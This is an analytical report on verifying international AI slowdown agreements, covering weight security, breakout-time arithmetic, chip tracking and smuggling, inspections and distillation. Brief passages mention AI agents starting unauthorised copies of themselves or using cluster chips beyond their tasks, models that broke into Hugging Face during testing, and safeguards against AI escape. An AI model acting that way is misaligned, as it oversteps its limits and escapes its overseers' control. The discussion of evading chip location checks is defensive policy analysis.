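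Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that strong weight security might even make an agreement unnecessary for a while. If the United States kept its lead through chip export controls and very strong protection of its weights, it could regulate its own companies without fearing that frontier development would move abroad. Most of their paper is about what governments could do if that isn't enough.

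### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American nonprofit where Scher and Thiergart wrote that paper, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing that development and acknowledges that the political will doesn't exist yet. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers possible text for a treaty that would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with its own inspectors.

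The draft measures training in operations, the individual calculations that chips carry out. A developer could use up to 10²² operations on a training run without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it would have to send the agency its training code in advance, and the agency could refuse permission. The draft bans larger runs. For post-training, the further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³ operations. Any further training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training.

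The draft would also require anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, to keep them in a declared facility monitored by the agency. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI describes all of these thresholds as best guesses.

No article in the draft requires developers to guard the weights of existing frontier models. Its security rules mainly cover what the agency would handle. Developers would have to give the agency copies of a model in training on request, and the agency would have to store them securely. It would test models at its own facilities or on monitored clusters, and no government would get access to another's models without the owner's consent.

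The hardware limit gives some protection against a thief. Outside the declared facilities, nobody could legally gather more than 16 H100s, which have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total. A model of several terabytes wouldn't fit unless the thief stored its weights less precisely, as Mistral had done with the model that leaked. Even then, the thief could serve only a few users at a time. This protection fails if a government has a larger cluster that inspectors haven't found.

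### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. The plan calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", rather than a single year.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace nearly all the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres called "whitesites", which each side's auditors can inspect. Existing companies keep training and selling models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts and use models of that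 level to work on alignment. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040.

Weights are much better protected at the whitesites than under MIRI's draft. The sites' outside connections are so slow that sending out a copy of a model would take decades, and guards search people for USB drives. Alexander describes these as precautions against escape attempts by the AI systems, but they would also hinder a human thief.

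To keep two terabytes of weights from leaving within ten years, a whitesite could send out no more than about six kilobytes a second on average, the equivalent of roughly a thousand words of text. A busy commercial service sends its customers far more than that, so a whitesite that sells AI to the public would need a looser limit and some way to tell an ordinary answer from a piece of the weights.

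Plan A would make companies publish their training methods but keep their weights secret. One of its authors estimates that covert projects (AI development that a government hides from the other parties) could use about 38% of the progress made under the agreement. He assumes that half of all progress comes from methods and data, that the other half comes from training compute and ends up in the weights, and that security protects 90% of the weights. On these assumptions, stolen weights account for only about 5 of the 38 percentage points, but the total would rise to about 83% if thieves could take all the weights.

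### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that abandons an agreement would need to reach the capability the agreement forbids. The idea comes from nuclear diplomacy and was central to the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Negotiators aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond if it cheated.

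An AI agreement can use the same reasoning. The time a covert project needs for a forbidden training run is

breakout time = W ÷ (N × r)

where W is the number of operations in the run, N is the number of hidden chips, and r is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second. Suppose that the forbidden capability takes a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and that a government has hidden 10,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed. The run takes 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

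Stolen weights shorten the training run. If they cut the remaining work to a tenth, the same 10,000 chips would finish in about five months. The tenth is an assumption because nobody has measured the reduction, though MIRI's draft also sets its limit for post-training at a tenth of its limit for training a new model.

| Hidden chips | Training from scratch | Starting from stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
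| 4,000 | About ten years | About a year |
| 10,000 | About four years | About five months |
| 40,000 | About a year | About five weeks |
| 500,000 | About a month | About three days |

To guarantee a breakout time of one year, inspectors would have to find every hidden cluster of more than about 40,000 chips if the weights are secure, or more than about 4,000 if someone has stolen them. Good weight security therefore makes up for some failures to find hidden chips.

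How much a covert project gains from stealing weights also depends on what it can download legally. Suppose the best open-weight model cuts the work to a fifth. The project in the example would then need nine or ten months without stealing anything, and a theft would only halve that time.

Breakout times are also hard to estimate, because AI helps to build better AI and progress may speed up along the way. One advocate of a pause therefore argues for aiming at a breakout time of at least two to three years, so that the actual time is likely to be at least one year. He would also destroy the weights of some current models, including GPT-6, to push every project's starting point back towards the best open-weight models. This would work only if the developers had kept those weights secure until then, because destroying the originals does not remove stolen copies.

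The last row of the table is close to Plan A's scenario, in which a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents while the world has about 200 million. A month is a short breakout time, but the formula covers only a single training run. An intelligence explosion (a rapid cycle in which AI systems build ever better successors) would also take a great deal of research and many experiments. The plan's forecasters calculate that a government would need more than a decade to set one off with the 1.5% of existing chips that inspectors might miss.

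Stolen weights could also shorten that decade. By the mid-2030s, the models in the whitesites match the best human experts, and a government that copied one could run it on its hidden chips to do research for its project. The speedup would depend on how many copies those chips could run.

### Watching every copy

Limits on training don't cover existing models, so an agreement may also have to govern how people use them, for instance by barring their use in AI research or requiring safeguards on anything a government deploys. Scher and Thiergart think many possible agreements would need to monitor inference, which they call difficult because the monitors have to know about every running copy of a model.

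Scher and Thiergart's most promising proposal is to keep the weights inside a data centre with strong security and monitor that data centre closely. Parties could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, 128 chips have fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry text to and from users, but not the much heavier traffic between chips training a model together. It would also slow down anyone trying to copy the weights out.

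If a copy of the weights is stolen, inspectors at the declared data centres may not notice. The logs there will match the chips and every request will follow the rules, while the stolen copy runs in an undeclared building. Under MIRI's draft, when the agency can't tell what chips are doing, it switches them off and checks that they stay off, but it can do this only with chips it knows about.

Secure weights are more important in a slowdown like Plan A than in a complete halt. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the most capable model a thief could take would be one that predates the treaty or a small one trained since. Under Plan A, models keep improving until the mid-2030s, so a theft then would be far more damaging than one in the first year. Security therefore has to improve along with the models.

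### Trusting the other side's security

Under an agreement, each government also relies on the other governments' security. If a criminal group steals a Chinese company's model, the United States faces the same danger as if the group had stolen an American one. A government that doubts its partner's security has reason to keep a secret AI project as insurance, and the partner may then do the same.

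The thief may also be a party to the agreement. A government that wanted to cheat could order one of its own companies to hand over a copy of the weights. An engineer in the data centre might hand one over out of patriotism or under threat. Neither case would look like a break-in, and the company might help to hide the transfer.

Plan A guards against this mainly by placing the other side's auditors in each whitesite. MIRI's draft also relies on whistleblowers. It would protect anyone who reports a violation from retaliation and require governments to offer them and their families asylum. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well, and note that such measures have strong precedents. An engineer who helped to copy a model would know about the copying even if the network logs had no record of it.

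Each side still has to convince the other that no copy of the weights exists elsewhere, and proving that something never happened is much harder than proving that it did. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, lists this problem among the main challenges of checking AI agreements, along with the "transparency-security tradeoff".

Because of that tradeoff, a common objection to inspections is that the inspectors are themselves a security risk. The more they see, the more they can pass on to their own governments. Under MIRI's draft, the agency would receive the complete training code for every declared run above 10²² operations and could ask for copies of the models. If it did, its storage would hold models from many countries and be an obvious target for spies.

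The draft addresses this by restricting what inspectors can take away. Agency staff would view training data only under supervision, with a log of what they open and safeguards against copying. The inspected country would have to approve the members of any surprise inspection team, and they could tell the agency's council only what is relevant to the treaty.

Technology could reduce the risk further by letting one side check a claim without seeing the secrets behind it. Scher and Thiergart discuss trusted execution environments, secure areas within chips that would run only code both parties have approved. They also suggest data centres that both sides trust, where a verifier could rerun part of a declared job to check that the other side described it honestly. But they doubt that today's chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and they say most of the mechanisms in their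 paper still need years of research.

Scher and Thiergart expect physical access to substitute for the missing technology until it is ready. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely on human inspectors, the method most likely to leak secrets. They want developers to start early on securing weights against theft and on the slower technical work, so that both are ready when governments need them.

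### How long might an agreement last?

One Plan A author, citing a co-author's work, estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. He estimates about a 20% risk that a covert project would overtake the parties to the agreement or come close enough to force them to act. He considers a breakdown slightly less bad than a successful covert project, but a greater danger overall because it is much more likely.

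These estimates are personal judgements. The precedents Alexander cites fit the higher figure. The Iran deal lasted barely two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. If the risk were the same every year, a 50% chance over ten years would mean about 7% a year and 75% over twenty years. The estimates are therefore a reason to prefer agreements that get their safety work done quickly.

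In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20%. Even if it does, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

In its scenario, the AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. The 20% estimate is higher partly because it includes projects that only come close. A reader of the group's blog objected that a government might cheat anyway, because the agreement slows its rival down even if the covert project never wins. Secure weights don't remove that motive, but they weaken the covert project and so reduce what a government can expect to gain by cheating.

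A breakdown is more dangerous the longer the agreement has lasted, because the world will have built far more chips by then. Kokotajlo wants the new data centres destroyed if the deal fails, which would return both sides to roughly where they started. To make that credible, Plan A would put the new American data centres in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. Each country would struggle to defend its chips so close to its rival, but could destroy them before the rival seized them.

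Models are harder to destroy than data centres. After eight years under Plan A, they would be far more capable than any that existed at the start. A government that had hidden a copy would still have it after both sides had destroyed their new data centres, and would begin the next race years ahead. Plan A can return both sides to the starting point only if no weights have left the whitesites.

### What if training becomes cheaper?

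Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, which weakens any limit on chips or operations. RAND estimates the recent gain at roughly threefold a year. After two years of progress at that rate, the four-year run in the breakout example would take about five months, the same as with the assumed theft. After almost six years, a run within MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations could match a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations today. A covert project with both stolen weights and two years of better methods would need only about sixteen days, because the two effects multiply.

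In response, MIRI's draft would restrict research on better training methods, more efficient chips, and ways to train across many scattered computers. The agency could interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. It could also lower the limits on operations, and in urgent cases its director could do so immediately for thirty days. These rules would severely restrict science, and a government could enforce them much more easily on a company's research than on a mathematician's private thinking.

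Plan A allows research to continue but steers it towards progress that depends on compute, because a data centre is easier to guard than an idea. The plan is also meant to finish within a decade or two, before a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous model. Alexander concedes that an agreement between parties who don't trust each other becomes impossible at that point, because anyone could hide a few small machines.

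The threefold rate comes from a period when companies spent heavily on experiments, so progress would probably slow under either agreement. But if better methods eventually make a training run cheap, old weights will lose most of their value, and guarding them will be much less useful. Weight security therefore protects an agreement for a limited time, and how long depends on how well the parties slow research.

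### Settling a dispute over a suspected theft

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for describing at length how the two governments would watch and threaten each other while giving little detail on how they would settle a disagreement. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries. The critic doubts that either country would give its rival so much power over its economy without knowing the rules in advance.

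One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include. He thought even openness plus mutual threats would be much better than the current situation, and said the team would welcome a better design. The critic was not persuaded, arguing that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar shows when someone has launched missiles, while the only warning of dangerous AI might come from a panel of experts who disagree.

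A suspected theft of weights could easily cause such a dispute. Suppose auditors see unusual traffic leaving a Chinese whitesite. China blames a faulty backup, and the United States suspects the Chinese army now has a copy of the weights. Neither can prove its case, and the United States must decide whether to stay in the agreement.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, an accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The agency's council of fifteen countries can then order an inspection by majority vote, demand more monitoring, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty allows governments to sabotage or attack the hardware of anyone trying to build superintelligence. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto over inspections, so the other members could outvote the United States or China. The critic of Plan A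 expects that any procedure acceptable to one of those two countries would tend to be unacceptable to the other.

The procedure would also work better for chips than for weights. A government has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and during that time officials can watch the site and search everyone who leaves. That is enough to stop the government from moving thousands of chips, but a copy of the weights may have left months earlier.

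## Why must large compute be guarded too?

A stolen model is useless until someone runs it, and running a frontier model takes many expensive chips. A government that knows where the large collections of chips are may therefore be able to limit what a thief does with stolen weights, even if it can't tell whether weights have leaked. Compute also needs guarding because anyone with enough of it can train a strong model in secret without stealing anything, and because intruders, employees or AI agents can misuse a developer's own cluster, where the weights and the chips are already in one place.

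### How many copies can a thief run?

A thief's chips need enough memory to hold the weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a four-terabyte model takes at least 50 of them. Once loaded, one set of weights can work on many tasks at the same time. Each task has its own running copy of the model, called an instance, and the number of instances depends on how fast the chips produce tokens:

instances = N × T ÷ s

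where N is the number of chips, T is the number of tokens each chip produces per second, and s is the number of tokens per second that each instance needs.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published figures for a 24-hour period in February 2025. An average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China, produced 168 billion tokens, and each user received about 20 tokens a second. Each chip therefore produced roughly 1,070 tokens a second, enough for about 50 instances at that speed. A frontier model in 2026 probably needs more computation for each token, so the right-hand column below assumes ten times as much.

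| Chips | Instances of DeepSeek's 2025 models | Instances of a model ten times as demanding |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| 660,000 | 33 million | 3.3 million |

The top row is an overestimate, because DeepSeek reached its speed by spreading each model over many linked servers, which a thief with only a hundred chips can't do. But a few hundred instances running around the clock would be plenty for a hacking campaign. A hundred H100s cost about $3 million at 2025 prices, which a state could easily afford, and a criminal group might rent them. The need for compute therefore does little to stop a thief whose plans require only a few instances.

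Compute matters much more if the thief wants to catch up with the leader. The bottom row is about the size of the American developer xAI's chip stock at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). *Diversion and resale* counts newer chips by how many H100s they equal. A thief with 10,000 chips would have the same model as a company with that stock but could run only one instance for every 66 of the company's. If both used the model for AI research, the company would get far more work done.

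### Misusing the developer's own cluster

An intruder who takes over part of a developer's cluster can use the model already running there. They need no chips of their own and don't have to copy the weights out, so there are no terabytes of outgoing data for the network team to notice. One percent of a 100,000-chip cluster is 1,000 chips, enough for about 5,000 instances of the more demanding model. An insider could do the same by labelling a job as routine testing, or could use the chips to train a model for someone else.

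AI agents that work inside the cluster could start extra copies of themselves or use its chips for a task nobody gave them. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at the time. The Institute for Progress (IFP) sees the incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute as a sign that developers already struggle to monitor and control new models.

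Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, a check they designed for treaty inspectors but that a company could also use on itself. The data centre registers every job, someone verifies the entries, and the unexplained chip-hours must be too few to carry out a violation. A 100,000-chip cluster has 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If approved jobs account for 2.37 million of them, the other 30,000 would keep 1,250 chips busy all day. Some chips are always idle or broken, so there will always be some unexplained chip-hours, and a careful intruder would try to use no more than the usual amount.

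### Sales records and export controls

Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so the search for hidden chips can start with their customer lists. Governments already require some record-keeping. In January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules for chip makers as part of a decision to allow some sales to China. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, chip makers must check who their customers are and show that those customers check their own customers. They must also vouch for the physical security of the places where the chips go, and a third-party laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than reported.

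Plan A would require every factory, buyer and data centre to register and accept inspections, and anyone reselling chips would need the government's permission. IFP more modestly proposes that the Commerce Department's export-control office track where US chips are sold.

The United States has required a licence to export its most powerful chips since 2022 and has denied licences for China by default, as C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) explains. The Trump administration has made exceptions, allowing case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips. Nvidia has since said it stopped selling the H200 to China.

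The controls left a gap because Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that on 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict chip shipments to Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies had been renting them, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A proposed Remote Access Security Act would give the department authority over such rentals.

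### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would be additional.

Epoch AI's researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. They added up the chips that court cases and press reports say left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. They also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each one probably handles, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate gives more weight to the first method because it is based on specific cases.

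Two cases account for almost 90% of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of diversions. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of hardware to a front company that passed it on to China. In the indictment, they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth arrived. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Megaspeed says it complies with export laws and will cooperate with US authorities.

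The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's median guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators have found a quarter of it. Other estimates are similar but offer limited support because they share a method. Epoch AI modelled its count of Chinese sellers on work by CNAS (2025), an American think tank, which estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024.

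Trade records seem to reveal only a small part of total diversion. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of about $13.4 million. Nvidia draws the opposite conclusion from the small number of proven cases. In a statement quoted in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), it called the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" next to the capacity China already has.

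### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A server can help to verify a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,500 kilometres away. Timing replies to several servers narrows the area. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner.

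The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a small device in Singapore that replied in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart therefore think location checks probably need better tamper protection than chips had in 2024.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips sent abroad. Companies could choose to inspect facilities, attest to the chips' location or use signals from the chips. Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that signals are the hardest method to evade and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, also found them the cheapest. The bill would still let a chip maker choose a weaker method.

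The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that they could of course meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

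The company has since made part of the argument moot. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install Fleet Intelligence, a program that can show US auditors where the chips are.

The bill is close to becoming law. Support in Congress grew in November after reports about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive. On 3 December the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, along with two other measures on chips. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress still has to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.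 The Trump administration commented on the measures in November but did not endorse them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

Even if the act passes, it will show only where chips are. It can't switch off a chip found in the wrong country, and it doesn't cover the chips China makes itself. An agreement like Plan A would need China to apply similar rules to Huawei, its main designer of AI chips.

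### Inspections and controls on the chips themselves

Inspectors could start work without any new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe teams that visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. No international body does this yet, but Nvidia already inspects some customers. One $120 million order, which a broker was arranging for a Chinese electrical appliance company, was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff.

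Such visits can miss smuggled servers. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2025 that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers to pass inspections. An inspector who checks only serial numbers can record a server as present when it is already in China.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's upfront price. Recording the much heavier traffic inside the building is harder. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes combining taps with spot checks. The data centre would commit in advance to a record of its work, and inspectors would pick random samples to examine on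 computers cut off from any network. Neither side would have to trust the other's AI chips.

Other proposals put the controls on the chip or next to it. Scher and Thiergart discuss a design in which a secure processor beside each AI chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory and decide which other chips it may connect to. Opening the enclosure would destroy the chip. In 2024, they thought developers could design and test a version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

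Plan A would eventually let both governments halt work on any chip in a monitored data centre, and would rely on cruder kill switches until the technology is ready. Foster plans a 2027 bill that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. These controls are all still proposals in December 2026, and *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology for data centres is one to two years away. To speed this up, IFP wants the US government and industry to form a consortium to build a fully verifiable data centre.

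### How much compute could a government hide?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments in Plan A could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. Auditors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most advanced AI chips. Rodriguez and Cox similarly report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that a government could declare.

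The group's forecasters also estimated how much compute China could divert to a covert project. They assumed that China starts a year before the agreement and acts competently, that the United States carries out the plan's policies just as competently, and that China must avoid leaving unambiguous evidence. Their central estimate is about 0.5% of the world's AI compute, with an 80% chance that the share is between 0.1% and 1.4%. Team members' intuitions differed, and they describe their uncertainty as substantial.

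In the plan's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so a covert project with half a percent of them would have a million. Those chips could run about five million instances of the more demanding model in the earlier example, if frontier models were no more demanding by then. How soon the project could train a stronger model depends on its breakout time.

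The estimates are hard to reconcile because they are percentages of different totals. *Introducing Plan A* applies the 98.5% to each country's own chips, whereas the 0.5% refers to the whole world's. By Epoch AI's figures, China had about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so 0.5% of the world's total would be more than 5% of China's. If only 1.5% of China's chips went missing, the covert project could not reach that size unless it got most of its chips from abroad or China's share of the world's compute grew a great deal.

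Today's smuggling also shows how far chip tracking would have to improve for the plan to work. In Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's compute, twice the share that the plan expects to be untraceable. However, the Chinese government may know about smuggled chips, and under an agreement it would have to declare them. Chips already smuggled also matter less as the world builds more. By 2029, all those smuggled through 2025 would make up about a third of one percent of the plan's 200 million.

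### Doubts about tracking chips

Splitting a training run between many sites would make it harder to find. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. So far this approach is far behind the frontier. The Astral Codex Ten essay puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used specialised AI chips. Plan A calculates that training a frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could enlist in secret.

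Better methods could undermine chip tracking more completely. A reader of *AI 2040* argued that researchers will probably publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which limits on large clusters won't help. He wanted to restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another reader replied that both governments would then know the method and could run it on hardware the other would never find. One of the plan's authors was open to stricter limits if they had political support, but worried that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. For now, frontier training takes very large clusters, which gives governments something to track.

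Critics of Plan A have also called its chip rules a surveillance state. The essay answers that the rules apply to chips costing about $40,000 each and to the companies that make and house them, so nobody would need a licence for a laptop. It compares them to the American rules for addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections. But the essay concedes that those rules cause missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages, which makes the comparison less reassuring. If consumer devices became powerful and numerous enough to train dangerous models, Plan A would also limit or redesign them. Location checks could be fairly unintrusive, because a chip might reveal only its general location.

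Monitoring is cheap compared with the data centres. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new site. Lost sales would probably cost chip makers more. Nvidia warned in July that the proposed limits on Southeast Asia could have "a material impact on our business". It earned $2.4 billion from sales to China in the three months to October, even without its best chips.

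## Is it enough to guard the weights?

A company can protect every copy of its weights and still lose much of its lead, because rivals can reach the same abilities in other ways. They can train their own models on the answers that the company's model gives to customers. They can also learn the company's methods from an employee or a published paper, or work them out independently.

### How distillation works

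To distill a model, a developer sends it a large number of prompts, collects its answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way from larger Gemini models, as the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate, and academics often distill commercial models for research.

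A company that distills its own model can see the probability the model gave to every possible next token. Outside customers usually see only the finished text, so they have less to learn from. That text is much more useful for training if it includes the model's reasoning, the step-by-step working before the final answer. Without the reasoning, the data is very hard to train on, according to Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert suggests that Google stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation, although outside researchers had been building on that material.

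### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory (2026) on distillation by Chinese companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They wrote that the Chinese government probably knew. They alleged that the companies got around American restrictions by using resellers that hide where requests come from, and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies claimed that distillation was the core of these companies' AI development.

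Others had made similar accusations in less detail. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about Chinese distillation in April.

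The agencies named the American models each company used and the skills it wanted to copy, but in their passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot they didn't explain how they knew. They inferred that distillation was central from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is weak evidence for this, because a company can collect billions of tokens and gain little from them.

Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*), only five weeks after Anthropic released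 Fable 5, and Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for part of that time. A company can add distilled data late in training, so the claim is possible, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3.

The agencies called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek had written that the figure covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments.

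China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It also said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that four of the companies did not immediately respond to questions. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, from the state newspaper Global Times, said the agencies had provided no evidence. The ministry's point about common practice doesn't address the charge that these companies broke the terms of service and hid who they were, but it has some force as a complaint about double standards. American providers have long banned customers from using their models to build competitors, and Lambert wrote in February that nobody had acted against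 smaller developers who did so.

### How much does distillation contribute?

Once a model has learned to predict text, its developer shows it examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct solutions. Distilled data, meaning answers from a rival's model, helps mainly with the examples. It can't replace the model's own attempts, which reinforcement learning needs. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers put more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

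A researcher at the AI company Zyphra makes the same argument in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). Examples from a stronger model give reinforcement learning an easier start, but a developer can do without them. DeepSeek showed this in its R1 paper by training one version with reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that had only learned to predict text. The result was less efficient and somewhat odd, but it learned to reason. The researcher adds that Chinese companies could pay human experts to write examples, as American companies do, but distill because it is cheaper. Zyphra also trains on other companies' models, so the researcher has an interest in playing down the practice, as does Lambert to a lesser extent.

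Anthropic's February figures partly support them. The company attributes about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total. In Interconnects, Lambert calls this negligible for a company of DeepSeek's size. He takes MiniMax's 13 million exchanges and Moonshot's 3.4 million more seriously. He estimates they produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, roughly 8 to 20 times the size of the set of example answers used for Olmo 3, and enough to improve a model meaningfully. But these figures cover only the use of Claude that Anthropic detected.

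Other analysts think distillation matters more. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a Chinese effort to copy frontier reasoning, which it considers the most expensive capability to build. The American think tank CNAS (2026) lists distillation, espionage and access to foreign chips as the three ways Chinese developers try to overcome their shortage of compute.

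The disagreement is partly about which capability a rival wants. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a model enters a field where American companies are far ahead, such as advanced physics. Copying answers may therefore add little in a field where a model is already strong, such as coding, but a great deal where it is weak. He doubts anyone could easily express the overall benefit in months.

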